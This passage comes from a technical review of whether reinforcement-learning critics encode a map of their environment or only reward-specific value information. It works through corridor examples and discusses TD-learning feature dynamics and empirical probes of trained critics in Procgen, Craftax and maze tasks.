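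In the corridor, with κ = 1 and a reward of about −0.105 in every state, c is 1/0.9 and Z is exactly 0.9 times the successor representation for γ = 0.9. The uniform negative reward has the same effect as discounting. A reward-free map is therefore a special case of the reward-dependent one, in which every state has the same reward.

If we lower the reward in state 3 to −1 and leave the other rewards unchanged, the top eigenvector of Z changes from (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) to (0.79, 0.55, 0.16, 0.22). The entry for state 3 is now the smallest. The entry for state 4 also falls, although its reward has not changed, because state 3 separates it from the rest of the corridor.

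Tse and colleagues found the same pattern in four grid environments where most steps earned −1 and some tiles earned −20. The successor representation's top eigenvector showed how many steps apart states were, and the default representation's also showed where the −20 tiles were. When they used each representation to guide exploration, agents with the default representation avoided the −20 tiles better but visited slightly fewer states, because they sometimes had to take detours.

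This extra information makes the representation less reusable. The successor representation gives the default policy's values for any new reward. The default representation contains the rewards of all non-terminal states, so it can be reused only if those rewards stay the same and any changes are to the rewards at terminal states. It then gives the optimal values under the new rewards for the problem with the penalty. Tse and colleagues also warn that the exponentials of negative rewards can cause numerical problems, especially in tasks with long horizons.

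### Bisimulation metrics

The constructions so far assign features to states. A bisimulation metric assigns a distance to each pair of states, and treats two states as close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup proposed such metrics for Markov decision processes in 2004. For a fixed policy, one common version is

d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γW(P_s, P_t).

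P_s and P_t are the distributions over the next state from s and t. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distances inside W are values of d itself, so the definition is recursive, like the Bellman equation.

States 1 and 4 are the furthest apart on the map, but with rewards at both ends of the corridor, the distance between them is 0. This is because both give a reward of 1 and then lead to an end or a middle state with equal probability. The distance between states 2 and 3 is also 0, and the distance between an end state and a middle state is 1. If only the right end gives a reward, no two states are at distance 0, and the distances between neighbours from left to right are 0.34, 0.76 and 1.34.

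In both cases, d equals the difference in value, but it can be larger. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 and then nothing, while another gives nothing and then a reward of 1 on the next step. At γ = 0.9, both have a value of 0.9, but the distance between them is 1.8. The metric thus contains some information about when the reward arrives that V does not.

Bisimulation differs most clearly from the default representation when every state has the same reward. All bisimulation distances are then zero, so the corridor collapses to a single point, while the default representation becomes the complete map. Training methods that use bisimulation push the distances between a network's features towards d, so they don't encourage the network to keep structure that is irrelevant to reward.

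### Choosing a reference for a trained critic

We can compare a critic with one of these sets by measuring how close their spans are. Lyle and Rowland use principal angles for this. The angle is 0° for a direction that both spans share and 90° for a direction in one that is perpendicular to everything in the other. Lyle and Rowland compare learned features with the top eigenvectors of P, which they call eigen-basis functions.

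These eigenvectors, or proto-value functions, are the natural reference for topology. A researcher can calculate them exactly in a small environment and estimate them from sampled transitions in a larger one, but has to state which policy they describe. The first few Krylov features are a reference for reward content. V itself is a poor reference because it lies in the span of every accurate critic's features. The default representation is useful only if rewards vary between non-terminal states, because otherwise its eigenvectors are those of the successor representation. For bisimulation metrics, the researcher instead compares d with the distances between the critic's feature vectors.

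A critic's features can closely match the proto-value functions and still be specific to the reward. Suppose a critic for the reward at the right end of the corridor has two features, the constant and V. Apart from the shared constant, their span is 16° from that of the first two proto-value functions and 25° from that of the constant and r, so they look more like a map than a reward-driven set. Yet V is entirely specific to the reward. If we move the reward to the left end and retrain the critic, its second direction turns by 31° but is again 16° from the map, so only the replacement test detects the change.

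A critic's features can also match several references at once. With rewards at both ends, the Krylov features (1, 0, 0, 1) and (½, ½, ½, ½) span the same space as two indicator features, one for the end states and one for the middle states, which are the groups that the bisimulation metric forms. Two eigenvectors of P, the constant vector and the one that contrasts the ends with the middle, also span this space. A critic with this span therefore matches the reward-driven features, the bisimulation grouping and a set of reward-free eigenvectors. The eigenvectors do not depend on the reward, but the reward determines which of them the critic needs.

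The number of features also matters. In the corridor, a critic with four independent features spans every function of the state, so it contains every reference and all the angles to them are zero. The same can easily happen with a large network in a small environment. A researcher can then limit the comparison to the few directions in which the features vary most and use an untrained network as the baseline, as for probes.

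The most informative tests use rewards for which the reference feature sets disagree. With reward at both ends of the corridor, for example, proto-value functions separate the left half from the right, while Krylov features and bisimulation metrics merge them. A single goal at one end is a weak test because the slowest pattern, the value function and the bisimulation distances all put the states in the same order.

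## Does temporal-difference learning leave a map of the environment in the critic?

How a critic learns may affect what its features encode. Lyle and Rowland make the main theoretical case that TD learning produces a map. They show that a TD learner corrects its errors fastest along fast patterns, so the remaining error lies along the top eigenvectors of P. If a critic makes very many predictions from shared features, using fixed head weights, the features evolve in the same way. If there is also no reward, their span converges to that of the top eigenvectors. Lyle and Rowland expect deep critics to behave much like this simplified model. The mathematics is correct, but each step of the argument requires conditions that are harder to meet than the last.

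### Which errors TD learning corrects last

We can start with a critic that stores a separate estimate for each state and updates all of them continuously. TD learning moves each estimate towards its target, so the estimates V_t at time t change at the rate

dV_t/dt = r + γPV_t − V_t.

Because V satisfies the Bellman equation, V = r + γPV, the error V_t − V changes at the rate −(I − γP)(V_t − V), which has no reward term. An error along the eigenvector u_k therefore decays exponentially at the rate 1 − γλ_k.

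Errors that change slowly from state to state decay slowly because the targets share them. If every estimate in the corridor is too low by 1, every target is too low by 0.9, so the gap that drives learning is only 0.1. If the errors instead alternate from state to state, the targets err in the opposite direction to the estimates, so the gap is larger and the errors shrink faster. The table shows the fraction of an initial error left at time 5, which is about 50 updates of every state at a learning rate of 0.1.

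| Pattern | Decay rate under TD | Left at time 5 under TD | Left at time 5 under Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Left against right | 0.364 | 0.16 | 0.007 |
| Ends against middle | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Fast alternation | 1.64 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |

These decay rates are the reciprocals of the amplification factors, so the patterns that dominate V are the last ones TD learning acquires. Lyle and colleagues give another reason for this order. When P has perpendicular eigenvectors, the squared TD error weights each pattern's squared error by (1 − γλ_k)². In the corridor, an alternating error counts 268 times as much as a constant error of the same size, so correcting a constant offset reduces the TD error very little.

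The map is in the critic's error, the difference between its estimate and V, and the estimate itself can look quite different. If the corridor's critic starts with estimates of zero and the reward is at the right end, its first estimates are proportional to the reward. The left-against-right pattern accounts for 57% of the variation between states in these first estimates, as it does in the reward. Its share of the variation in the estimates rises to 72% at time 1 and 89% at time 5, and ends at the 92% we found in V. The estimate becomes more map-like as the error fades because V is map-like.

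In an environment without reward, V is zero, so the estimate is the error. Lyle and Rowland stress that a TD learner picks up information about the transitions even there. However, a single estimate ends up pointing only along the top eigenvector, which is constant across states. Recovering more requires several estimates with different starting points. Lyle and Rowland prove that the errors of K such estimates approach the span of the top K eigenvectors for almost every choice of starting points.

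The proof assumes that P has a full set of real eigenvectors and that no two eigenvalues have the same absolute value. The corridor violates the second assumption because it has eigenvalues of 0.707 and −0.707. The result still holds there because the decay rate depends on the sign and so differs clearly between the two. The "top" eigenvectors are therefore those with the largest signed eigenvalues, the order Lyle and colleagues use, so an eigenvalue of −0.9 ranks near the bottom.

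### Monte Carlo learning and longer targets

The average Monte Carlo target is V, so dV_t/dt = V − V_t. Every pattern in the error decays at a rate of 1, and the estimate moves in a straight line from its starting point to V. The error shrinks without changing shape, so it never contains anything about P that was not already in V or the starting point. A Monte Carlo critic and a temporal-difference critic can therefore learn the same V from the same experience but contain different information during learning.

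Many critics use targets between these extremes. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards and bootstraps from the estimate n steps ahead. TD(λ) averages targets of every length, multiplying the weight by a fixed fraction for each additional step. Lyle and Rowland show that both methods have the same eigenvectors as one-step TD but different decay rates. For n steps the rate is 1 − (γλ_k)ⁿ. The rates in the corridor are as follows, with a fraction of 0.95 for TD(λ).

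| Pattern | One step | Two steps | Five steps | TD(λ), 0.95 | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Left against right | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Ends against middle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast alternation | 1.64 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1 |

With two-step targets, the error pattern that alternates in sign from state to state lasts as long as the one that contrasts the left and right sides of the corridor. The alternating pattern's sign flips twice over the two steps, so the target reproduces the error. The remaining error then mixes the smoothest non-constant pattern with the roughest one, so an even number of steps can distort the map. With five-step targets or TD(λ), the non-constant patterns decay at almost equal rates, and the error contains little information about the corridor.

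Longer targets have less effect on patterns that persist much longer than the targets look ahead. In the 30-state corridor with γ = 0.99, the slowest non-constant pattern decays at a rate of 0.015 under one-step TD and 0.24 under TD(λ) with λ = 0.95, which is still well below 1. A critic trained on such targets could therefore retain traces of a big environment's large-scale layout after losing the local detail.

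### From estimates to features

A deep critic computes its estimates as Φw, where Φ contains each state's features and w is the vector of output weights. The TD error changes both. With one output head, each state's features change by that state's TD error multiplied by w, so they move only along the direction of w. If w stays fixed, every combination of features perpendicular to w keeps its initial values.

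For example, suppose there is no reward and the corridor's critic has two features. One starts at 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the other starts at 1 in state 4 and 0 elsewhere. If a single fixed head adds the two features, training changes their sum but never their difference, (1, 0, 0, −1), which stays at an angle of 22.5° to the left-against-right eigenvector.

Lyle and Rowland remove this restriction by giving the critic M heads that all predict the same value function from the same features. The weights are random, independent and fixed. As M grows, the heads push the features equally in all directions, and with a suitable scaling of the weights the features of a critic without reward follow

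dΦ_t/dt = −(I − γP)Φ_t.

Each feature now behaves like a separate value estimate in an environment without reward, so the earlier result for several estimates applies. For almost every initialization, the span of the K features converges to the span of the top K eigenvectors.

With the same two starting features, the corridor's critic has these features at time 5:

| Feature | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
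|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.084 |
| Second | 0.084 | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Sum | 0.307 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.307 |
| Difference | 0.139 | 0.057 | −0.057 | −0.139 |

The sum of the two features is nearly constant, and their difference is the left-against-right pattern. The largest principal angle between the span of the features and the span of the first two eigenvectors falls from 45° at the start to 0.6°. There was no reward, so by the replacement test the features reflect only the environment's topology. They also shrink towards zero, which creates a separate problem when rewards are rare.

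### The map on the route and the reward at the destination

With a reward, each head's TD error contains r, and the sum over the heads adds a term to the equation:

dΦ_t/dt = −(I − γP)Φ_t + rεᵀ.

Here ε is a list of K random numbers, one per feature, that comes from adding up the heads' initial weights. The features now settle at

Φ_∞ = (I − γP)⁻¹rεᵀ = Vεᵀ.

Every column of Φ_∞ is V multiplied by a random number. With the reward at the right end of the corridor, each feature becomes a multiple of (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97), regardless of the number of features. Moving the reward to the left end would reverse this list, so every part of the final features depends on the reward.

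In this model, the span of the difference between the current and final features, Φ_t − Φ_∞, still converges to the top K eigenvectors, as it did without reward. The environment's structure therefore shows up in how the features approach their final values, which encode reward.

How much of the map a researcher finds depends on the measure. Some combinations of features are perpendicular to ε, so the reward does not affect them. They keep following the reward-free equation, and the span of the K features approaches the span of V and the top K − 1 eigenvectors. In the corridor with three features, these are V, the constant and the left-against-right pattern. Principal angles ignore how large the features are along each direction, so they would reveal this map late in training. However, by time 20 the left-against-right part of the initial features has shrunk to 0.07% of its original size.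 A researcher who keeps only the directions in which the features vary most would find V and little else.

The path the features take during learning may still matter when an agent is learning to act, because V changes with the policy and the features may never converge. Lyle and Rowland tested whether combining V with slow eigenvectors is useful in this case. They improved a policy step by step in a 30-state chain and measured how well features computed for one policy fitted the value functions of later ones. The eigenvectors fitted the next policy's value function better than the singular vectors of the successor representation when V was among the features, but the singular vectors generally did better without it. They calculated these features by formula, so the test shows how useful the features would be but not whether a critic learns them.

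Because the heads are fixed, a critic with many more heads than features also cannot make every head predict V. The same features would have to produce V through each head's different random weights. With K features and M heads, the average prediction at the end of training is only about K/M of the true value, or 5% for 10 features and 200 heads. The model describes how TD errors change the features, but its critic does not learn to predict value.

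### When the heads learn too

Ordinary critics update the weights w along with the features Φ. Lyle and Rowland warn that the features may then behave in complicated ways and need not encode any information about the environment. For example, if rewards are rare, the critic can learn to predict values near zero by shrinking w, and once w is close to zero the features stop changing.

Lyle and Rowland simulated both cases in a grid of four rooms with 105 states, 10 features, no reward and a random policy, using 1, 20 or 200 heads. With one head, the features changed little. With many fixed heads, they converged to smooth eigenvectors, as the theory predicts. When many heads could learn, a feature first came to resemble a smooth eigenvector, then moved to the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. In the corridor, that would be the alternating pattern. It depends only on P, so it passes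 the replacement test, but it is useless as a coordinate because it gives neighbouring states opposite signs. They leave the reason for this drift to future work.

Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, criticise the assumption of fixed weights and analyse critics whose heads learn. They prove that joint TD learning steadily reduces a weighted error in the value estimate if the agent's walk is reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from state i to state j as often as from j to i. In 100 random environments that probably lacked this property, the error still tended to fall, though not always steadily. To study the features rather than the accuracy of the output, they consider the extreme case in which the heads learn so much faster than the features that the head weights w are always at their best TD solution.

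In this case the features can only rotate. Their lengths and the angles between them never change, so they cannot all become copies of V as they do with fixed heads. Tang and Munos derive a condition for the features to stop moving, and with a single reward it holds only if the span of the features contains V or every feature is perpendicular to the reward. In the second case w is zero, so the features get no updates. This would happen in the corridor with the reward in state 4 if every feature were zero in that state. Otherwise, training ends when the critic can express V, which again leaves the other K − 1 directions undetermined.

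Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion in a different way. Their critic predicts the values of any number of reward functions, again with heads that are always at their best TD solution. If the rewards are the columns of a matrix G and all states count equally, the features can stop changing only when their span is an invariant subspace of (I − γP)⁻¹GGᵀ, meaning that multiplying any feature by this matrix keeps it in the span. For a single reward r, the matrix is Vrᵀ, which turns every vector into a multiple of V. A span is then invariant if it contains V or is perpendicular to r, as before.

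The result changes when the critic predicts a separate reward for every state. G is then the identity matrix, and the critic has to learn the whole successor representation. Its features can stop changing at any invariant subspace of P, such as the span of a few eigenvectors. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if P has a full set of real eigenvectors, all of these subspaces except the span of the top K eigenvectors are unstable, so a small disturbance would move the features away. Tang and Munos prove, for the same rewards but a symmetric P, that the trace of Φᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹Φ, which measures the features' total slowness, keeps rising until the features stop changing. For orthonormal features, this trace is highest when they span the top eigenvectors.

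Tang and Munos give no such guarantee for a single reward, and suggest that the reward may keep the features from learning only about P. In their simulations, the score also tended to rise with a single random reward, though it rose further with several. The single-reward result is weak evidence for a map, because a critic that learned only V would also show a large increase. In the corridor with the reward at the right end, a feature proportional to V scores 9.1 when scaled to length 1, compared with an average of 3.6 for a random direction and a maximum of 10 for one feature.

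TD and Monte Carlo learning can produce the same features when the critic predicts many rewards. Le Lan and colleagues show that a Monte Carlo critic that predicts a separate reward for every state learns the top singular vectors of the successor representation. When P is symmetric and all states count equally, these are the same as the top eigenvectors of P, which TD learns. In experiments with random 50-state environments and three features, the two methods learned the same features when P was symmetric and different ones when it was not. So although a Monte Carlo value estimate does not record the route, Monte Carlo learning can produce a map if the critic must predict enough different rewards.

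TD learning treats the target as a fixed number when it calculates how to change the network. A variant called the residual gradient method also accounts for how changing the network would alter the target. Under Le Lan and colleagues' formula, every span of K features is equally good for this variant when there is one reward per state. The residual gradient method therefore has no preference for slow patterns, even though it uses the same transitions and bootstrapped targets as TD.

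TD features may never settle, even with many rewards. Le Lan and colleagues give the example of three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle. Two eigenvalues of the transition matrix P are complex, and no two-dimensional invariant subspace contains the top eigenvector, so the features of a two-feature critic keep rotating through the three-dimensional space. They remain equally good for predicting value, but they differ depending on when the critic is examined. Policies with a preferred direction of travel are most likely to create such cycles.

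### From tables to neural networks

All of these models let training change each state's features separately. A network shares its weights between states, so an update in one state also alters the features and values of others. Lyle and colleagues describe this with a matrix 𝒦 that contains the effect of an update in each state on the value of every other. The value estimate of the network then follows

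dV_t/dt = 𝒦(r + γPV_t − V_t),

and the patterns that decay slowly are those of 𝒦(I − γP). They depend on what the network treats as similar as well as on P.

In the corridor, suppose an update in one state changes every other state's estimate by half as much as its own, so that 𝒦 has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The decay rate of a constant error rises from 0.1 to 0.5, while the other rates stay the same. The left-against-right pattern then disappears last, and even a single estimate's error would show the corridor's layout. If updates instead spread between states in proportion to the entries of the successor representation, 𝒦(I − γP) is the identity matrix. All errors then decay at the same rate, as in Monte Carlo learning, and the route contains no map. A network that already generalises along the environment's paths would therefore leave less of a map in its errors.

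Evidence from deep agents does not settle whether critics follow the simplified model. In their own deep experiments, on Atari games, Lyle and Rowland measured scores, not features. Lyle and colleagues measured how far an update in one state changes the predictions in others. On tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained with TD generalised less between states than randomly initialised ones, and their updates resembled those of a lookup table. They attribute this to TD encouraging networks to fit the non-smooth parts of the value function early. This does not rule out slow features in the last layer, but we would expect a critic that relied mainly on a smooth map to spread its updates between neighbouring states.

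The assumption that the heads learn very fast is also unrealistic. Tang and Munos found that raising the heads' learning rate in deep agents usually hurt performance, apparently because it left the shared layers with less to learn from.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, analyse a neural-network critic that learns from limited data. They constructed a family of environments in which each episode has H stages and each observation is a point on a sphere in d dimensions. The next observation and the reward depend on a few quadratic functions of the current observation, which the critic has to learn. Each stage has its own network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. After each batch of episodes, all the networks take one training step towards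 targets from the previous version of the critic.

The average target in these environments is a constant plus a quadratic function of the observation, whatever the next stage's current estimate is. Li and colleagues prove that if the quadratic part is strong enough, the first step changes the hidden layer so that its output correlates more with that part. To test the value of this change, they compare the full step with one that updates only the head, using the same data and targets. In the limit of unlimited data and width, the full step responds 2(d + 1) times as strongly to the quadratic part, or 22 times for d = 10. With enough data and a wide enough network, it also has a strictly lower prediction error than the head-only step.

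Li and colleagues then examine a version with two actions in which only the last stage gives a reward. The critic for the last stage learns from this reward in the first step, the one before it learns from the last stage's estimate in the second step, and so on back to the start. They prove that the estimates can be useful even when they are inaccurate. Each earlier stage's target uses the higher of the next stage's two action values. If these values are a constant plus or minus a small multiple of a quadratic function g, the higher one is the constant plus that multiple of |g|. Since g has a skewed distribution, |g| correlates with g. The earlier critic can therefore learn which of its observations lead to high or low values of g, even while the next stage's estimates are far too small.

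This adds a mechanism that the linear models lack. Features can form within a few updates in a nonlinear network whose heads learn at the same time, even in stages that give no reward. But the features are specific to the value target. In the two-action version, the transitions connect one or more quadratic functions at each stage to their counterparts at the next, and the optimal values depend on only one of them. Any others describe the dynamics equally well, but learning them would not help the critic fit its targets. By the replacement test, the choice of feature is reward content, although that feature's usefulness depends on the transitions.

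In any case, the construction gives a critic little opportunity to learn a map. In the two-action version, the probability of reaching any part of the sphere differs by at most 12.5% from that of a uniform draw, so there are no walls, bottlenecks or long paths. The part of the optimal values that distinguishes the actions is at most 1/96 as large at each stage as at the next, so three stages before the reward it is at most about a millionth of its final size. Each stage also has a separate network, whereas an ordinary critic uses the same features throughout the environment. The useful targets come from choosing the better action, but the data come from a random policy whose value is ½ in every state before the last stage. A critic trained to evaluate that policy would learn only a constant in those states.

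## What has been found inside trained critics

In theory, an ordinary critic can learn its environment's structure, features tied to its reward, or a mixture of the two. Researchers have begun to check trained networks by measuring the information in their features, editing their inputs, and reusing their features after moving the reward. The results show that critics' features track value closely. The evidence that critics also encode the environment's structure is weaker than it first appears.

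### Separate networks for the actor and the critic

Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games in which a random seed determines the layout of each level. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps. They used three actor-critic algorithms. The widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the actor and the critic on small batches of fresh experience. Phasic policy gradient (PPG) and its close variant DCPG add a periodic phase that trains the critic on much larger batches and also trains the actor's features to predict value. They ran each algorithm both with a network shared by the actor and critic and with separate networks.

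After training, they estimated four kinds of information in the features from 4,096 steps of play. Value information and consecutive-state information were introduced earlier; the latter reflects how easily one can recognise successive observations from their features. Level information is how much the features reveal about which training level the agent is in. Action information is high if the features before and after a step identify the action taken. For PPO, using separate networks instead of a shared one changed these quantities as follows.

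| Information | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Consecutive states | −96% | +324% |
| Level | −20% | +35% |
| Action | +23% | −48% |

PPG and DCPG agents specialised in the same directions. Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an imaginary agent that accepts or rejects parts arriving one at a time on an assembly line. Accepting a defective part ends the episode. To perform perfectly, the actor needs only two feature values, one for "accept" and one for "reject". Since the condition of one part is unrelated to that of the next, these features contain no information about consecutive states. The critic needs a different feature value for every possible return, which depends on how many parts are left. Its features therefore nearly determine the features at the next step. They also differ between levels, because some levels have more parts than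 others.

The increase in value information is harder to interpret, because it is almost as large in the actor, which had no training signal to predict value. Garcin and colleagues trace it largely to the data, since an agent with separate networks visits situations whose images contain more information about value. The features contain an estimated 89% of the images' value information in the shared network, 90% in the separate actor and 94% in the separate critic. Most of the 41% increase therefore seems to come from what the agent saw, and only a little from the critic extracting more of it. These percentages are rough, because the estimate is sometimes lower for the images than for the features computed from them, which is impossible. The ratios are capped at 100% for this reason.

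The shared PPO network was trained for three passes over each batch of experience, whereas the separate critic was trained for nine and the separate actor for one. Part of the critic's change may therefore come from extra training on value rather than from separation.

### Does consecutive-state information reveal a map?

The 324% increase looks like the study's best evidence that critics encode the environment's dynamics, and according to the paper's summary, the critic specialises in "value and dynamics information". However, the paper's explanation of the increase does not require the critic to encode the environment's structure. The Bellman equation relates each state's value to the values of the states that follow, so features that contain only V already carry information about the next step's features.

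In the corridor, the random walker spends equal time in all four states in the long run. Knowing its current state narrows the next one from four possibilities to two, which is one bit of information. Any features that give each state its own code score this maximum, so the measure can't distinguish between features that arrange the states differently.

Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure that takes distances into account. Their "dynamics awareness" compares the average distance between the features of successive states with the average distance between the features of a state and a randomly chosen one. It is 1 if successive states have identical features and 0 if they are no closer than random pairs. For the random walker in the corridor, the two measures give these results:

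| Features | Consecutive-state information | Dynamics awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Left-against-right eigenvector | 1 bit | 0.41 |
| V for a reward at the right end | 1 bit | 0.40 |
| Four indicator features | 1 bit | 0 |
| V for rewards at both ends | 0 bits | 0 |

Consecutive-state information is the same for a map, a value function and a set of arbitrary labels. Dynamics awareness rules out the labels, but it gives V almost the same score as the map. The scores separate a critic that tracks value from one with a map only when both ends have reward. V then gives states 1 and 4 the same value and scores zero on both measures, while the eigenvector's scores don't change. Either measure can therefore be evidence for a map only if the reward gives similar values to distant states. The Procgen study used each game's reward unchanged.

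The critic's loss of action information also counts against a detailed map of the environment, but not against a coarse one. Garcin and colleagues prove that if features preserve all the action information and all the consecutive-state information in the underlying states, they have the Markov property, meaning that the current features and action are enough to predict the next features. Separating the networks gave the critic's features more consecutive-state information but less action information, so it did not move them towards a complete model of the dynamics. Features that track value would often lose action information. For example, with rewards at both ends of the corridor, a step right from state 1 and a step left from state 4 produce the same change in V. A coarse map would lose it too, because a single step barely changes slow coordinates.

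### What auxiliary objectives did to actors and critics

The same study gives more direct evidence that consecutive-state information follows value. Garcin and colleagues added extra training objectives to the actor, the critic or both. One objective, MICo, is related to the bisimulation metrics but works from sampled transitions. It shapes the distances between features to reflect differences in value. Another trains the features to predict the environment's dynamics. Applying MICo to the actor usually increased consecutive-state, value and level information and reduced action information, while dynamics prediction generally did the reverse. The critic's features responded similarly.

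The value-based objective therefore raised consecutive-state information, which had seemed to show how much a critic had learned about dynamics, while the dynamics-based objective lowered it. So consecutive-state information is a poor guide to how much a critic has learned about transitions.

The table shows the share of the information in the images that the critic's features retained. The critic's figures also suggest that value training alone leaves out some of the dynamics.

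| Algorithm and objective on the critic | Value | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, none | 94% | 88% | 86% |
| PPO, MICo | 100% | 90% | 83% |
| PPO, dynamics prediction | 88% | 77% | 99% |
| PPG, none | 99% | 82% | 90% |
| PPG, MICo | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| PPG, dynamics prediction | 89% | 78% | 100% |

With dynamics prediction, the critic's features retained nearly all the action information. The share of value information fell in both algorithms, but PPO's drop was within the margin of error. MICo's effects on PPO's critic were also too small to distinguish from noise.

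The objectives also changed the data the agent collected. Applying MICo to the critic usually increased the information in the images about value and consecutive states, and applying dynamics prediction to the critic increased the information about actions. Because the networks were separate, the critic could affect the actor only through its predictions, which the algorithm uses to judge each action. Garcin and colleagues considered whether these predictions had taught the actor to extract more of the value information in the images. The share it extracted barely changed, so they conclude that in PPO the critic biases the actor towards collecting data relevant to the critic's own objective.

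This bias usually hurt performance. MICo on the critic lowered PPO's scores, and training the actor to predict how much better each action was than the critic expected made no clear difference. Using both together improved scores sharply and reduced the value information in the images.

Two critics trained from scratch can differ because their agents visited different states, even if the game and the reward are the same. Anyone comparing critics should compute their features on the same states, and preferably train them on the same data too.

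### States that a network treats as alike

Another way to examine features is to check which states they place close together. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) did this in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, using agents in a maze that neuroscientists had used to study mice. Reaching the goal in this maze takes six two-way choices.

Researchers have looked for symmetries known as MDP homomorphisms. Such a symmetry pairs up states and actions so that swapping each with its partner leaves all transitions and rewards unchanged. For example, in a corridor of four states with reward at both ends, we can swap states 1 and 4, states 2 and 3, and the actions left and right without changing the problem. If only the right end has reward, the same swap preserves the transitions but not the rewards, so these symmetries depend on the reward as well as the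 environment.

Halvagal and colleagues trained one network with DQN, which learns action values, and another with PPO. The networks were identical except for their output layers, and the PPO actor and critic shared all earlier layers. DQN gave similar features to symmetric states and much less similar features to states that only shared a best action. PPO did the opposite. This contrast is informative because the two groupings overlap little. Only 2.4% of state pairs were symmetric, while 30% shared a best action, and 5% of those were also symmetric.

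DQN also learns from stored past experience, while PPO learns from its current policy. To check whether this mattered, Halvagal and colleagues trained SARSA(n), a value-based algorithm that learns from its current policy. In a smaller maze with four choices, its features grouped symmetric states, as DQN's did, so learning to predict value seems to produce this grouping. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in the Atari game Pong, DQN again gave mirror-image states more similar features than other states, but the effect was weaker, especially in Pong.

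The paper describes these symmetries as reflecting the environment's structure. By the replacement test, however, the grouping partly reflects reward. Two side branches of the maze can be interchangeable when the goal is elsewhere, but not when it is in one of them. A diffusion-like map would keep the branches apart, because the agent has to leave one to reach the other. The finding is therefore closer to what we would expect from a bisimulation metric than from proto-value functions.

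A simpler explanation for the similarity is that symmetric states have equal optimal values, so a network that arranged states by value alone could show it too. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that in this maze a good encoding of the value function coincides with the symmetry, and they did not move the goal. A smaller part of the features could also distinguish the branches even though the average similarity is high.

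The PPO result suggests that an actor can strongly shape the features of a shared network. Halvagal and colleagues attribute the grouping by action to the actor's training signal, which seems to dominate the critic's. The PPO critic's value estimates were also less accurate than DQN's.

### Editing what a critic sees

Naderi and colleagues changed the input rather than the features. Besides the diamond test, they ran several similar experiments on the same PPO agent, which they had trained for 10 billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter. The agent has no memory and sees the area around it, its inventory, and its levels of health, food, water and energy. They chose suitable states from 10,000 recorded episodes, edited one or two things in each, and checked whether the critic's values followed the order that the game's rules imply.

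| What they edited | Expected result | Cases tested | Share as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Highest value when both are present | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | Highest value when both are present | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripeness of a plant | Ripe plant worth more than unripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Visible water, water level and health | Water adds most when both levels are low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
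| Visible cows, food level and health | Cows add most when both levels are low | 9,692 | 83.2% |
| Inventories from early and late in an episode | Late inventory lowers value in both scenes | 10,000 | 89.1% |

The critic gave the expected state the highest value much more often than chance, which would be a quarter of the time in the diamond and iron cases and half the time in the ripe plant case. It had also learned more than that diamonds are good, because it did not give a high value to a diamond that the agent had no tool to collect.

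Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, meaning that it has learned the environment's dynamics well enough to predict the future. But as the pickaxe rule showed, an accurate critic's output reflects only the rules that affect reward, and this narrower reading fits the same results.

The way the states were chosen favours the narrower reading. In the diamond, iron and plant tests, each state came from the step before the agent successfully collected the item, so the critic needed only to recognise a combination of things that immediately precedes reward. Naderi and colleagues note that the diamond test covers only diamonds the agent can collect at once. They also examined versions of the critic saved earlier in training and found that its orderings became reliable when the agent started to collect the relevant item. This could mean that the critic learns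 a rule because of the reward that comes with it, although an agent that has never collected a diamond has also had no chance to observe the rule.

The water and food tests are more demanding. They use states five steps before the agent drank or ate a cow, and the benefit arrives gradually because a lack of water or food slowly reduces health. To value water more when the agent is thirsty and weak, the critic has to reflect consequences that unfold over many steps, but only their total. A network that outputs a single number could do this without representing which states come in between.

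The inventory test gives the clearest example of a critic encoding rewards. For each episode, Naderi and colleagues took one observation from 20% of the way through and one from 80%, and swapped only their inventories. The late inventory lowered the predicted value in both scenes in 8,906 of 10,000 cases. This fits the critic using the inventory as a sign of progress, which predicts a lower value only because each achievement is rewarded once. If the game rewarded every repetition, the same items would let the agent earn more, and a full inventory would probably raise the value, even though the game's transitions would be the same.

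All these results come from a single training run. The study's confidence intervals measure only variation between episodes, so it is unclear whether a critic trained from a different random seed would rely on the inventory to the same extent. The edits are not perfectly neutral, since a removed diamond became stone, which the agent can also mine. The main limitation is that the tests examine only the critic's output, so they do not show what its features encode.

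### Moving the reward

The experiments so far examined critics trained on one reward. The closest thing to a reward swap is an earlier study, *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks* (Wijmans, Straub and colleagues, 2020), in which simulated robots had to find a named object, such as a fridge, in detailed scans of real rooms. The researchers randomly split the objects in each environment into two sets and trained several PPO agents on each set. Both groups had the same rooms, actions and form of reward, but different places earned reward.

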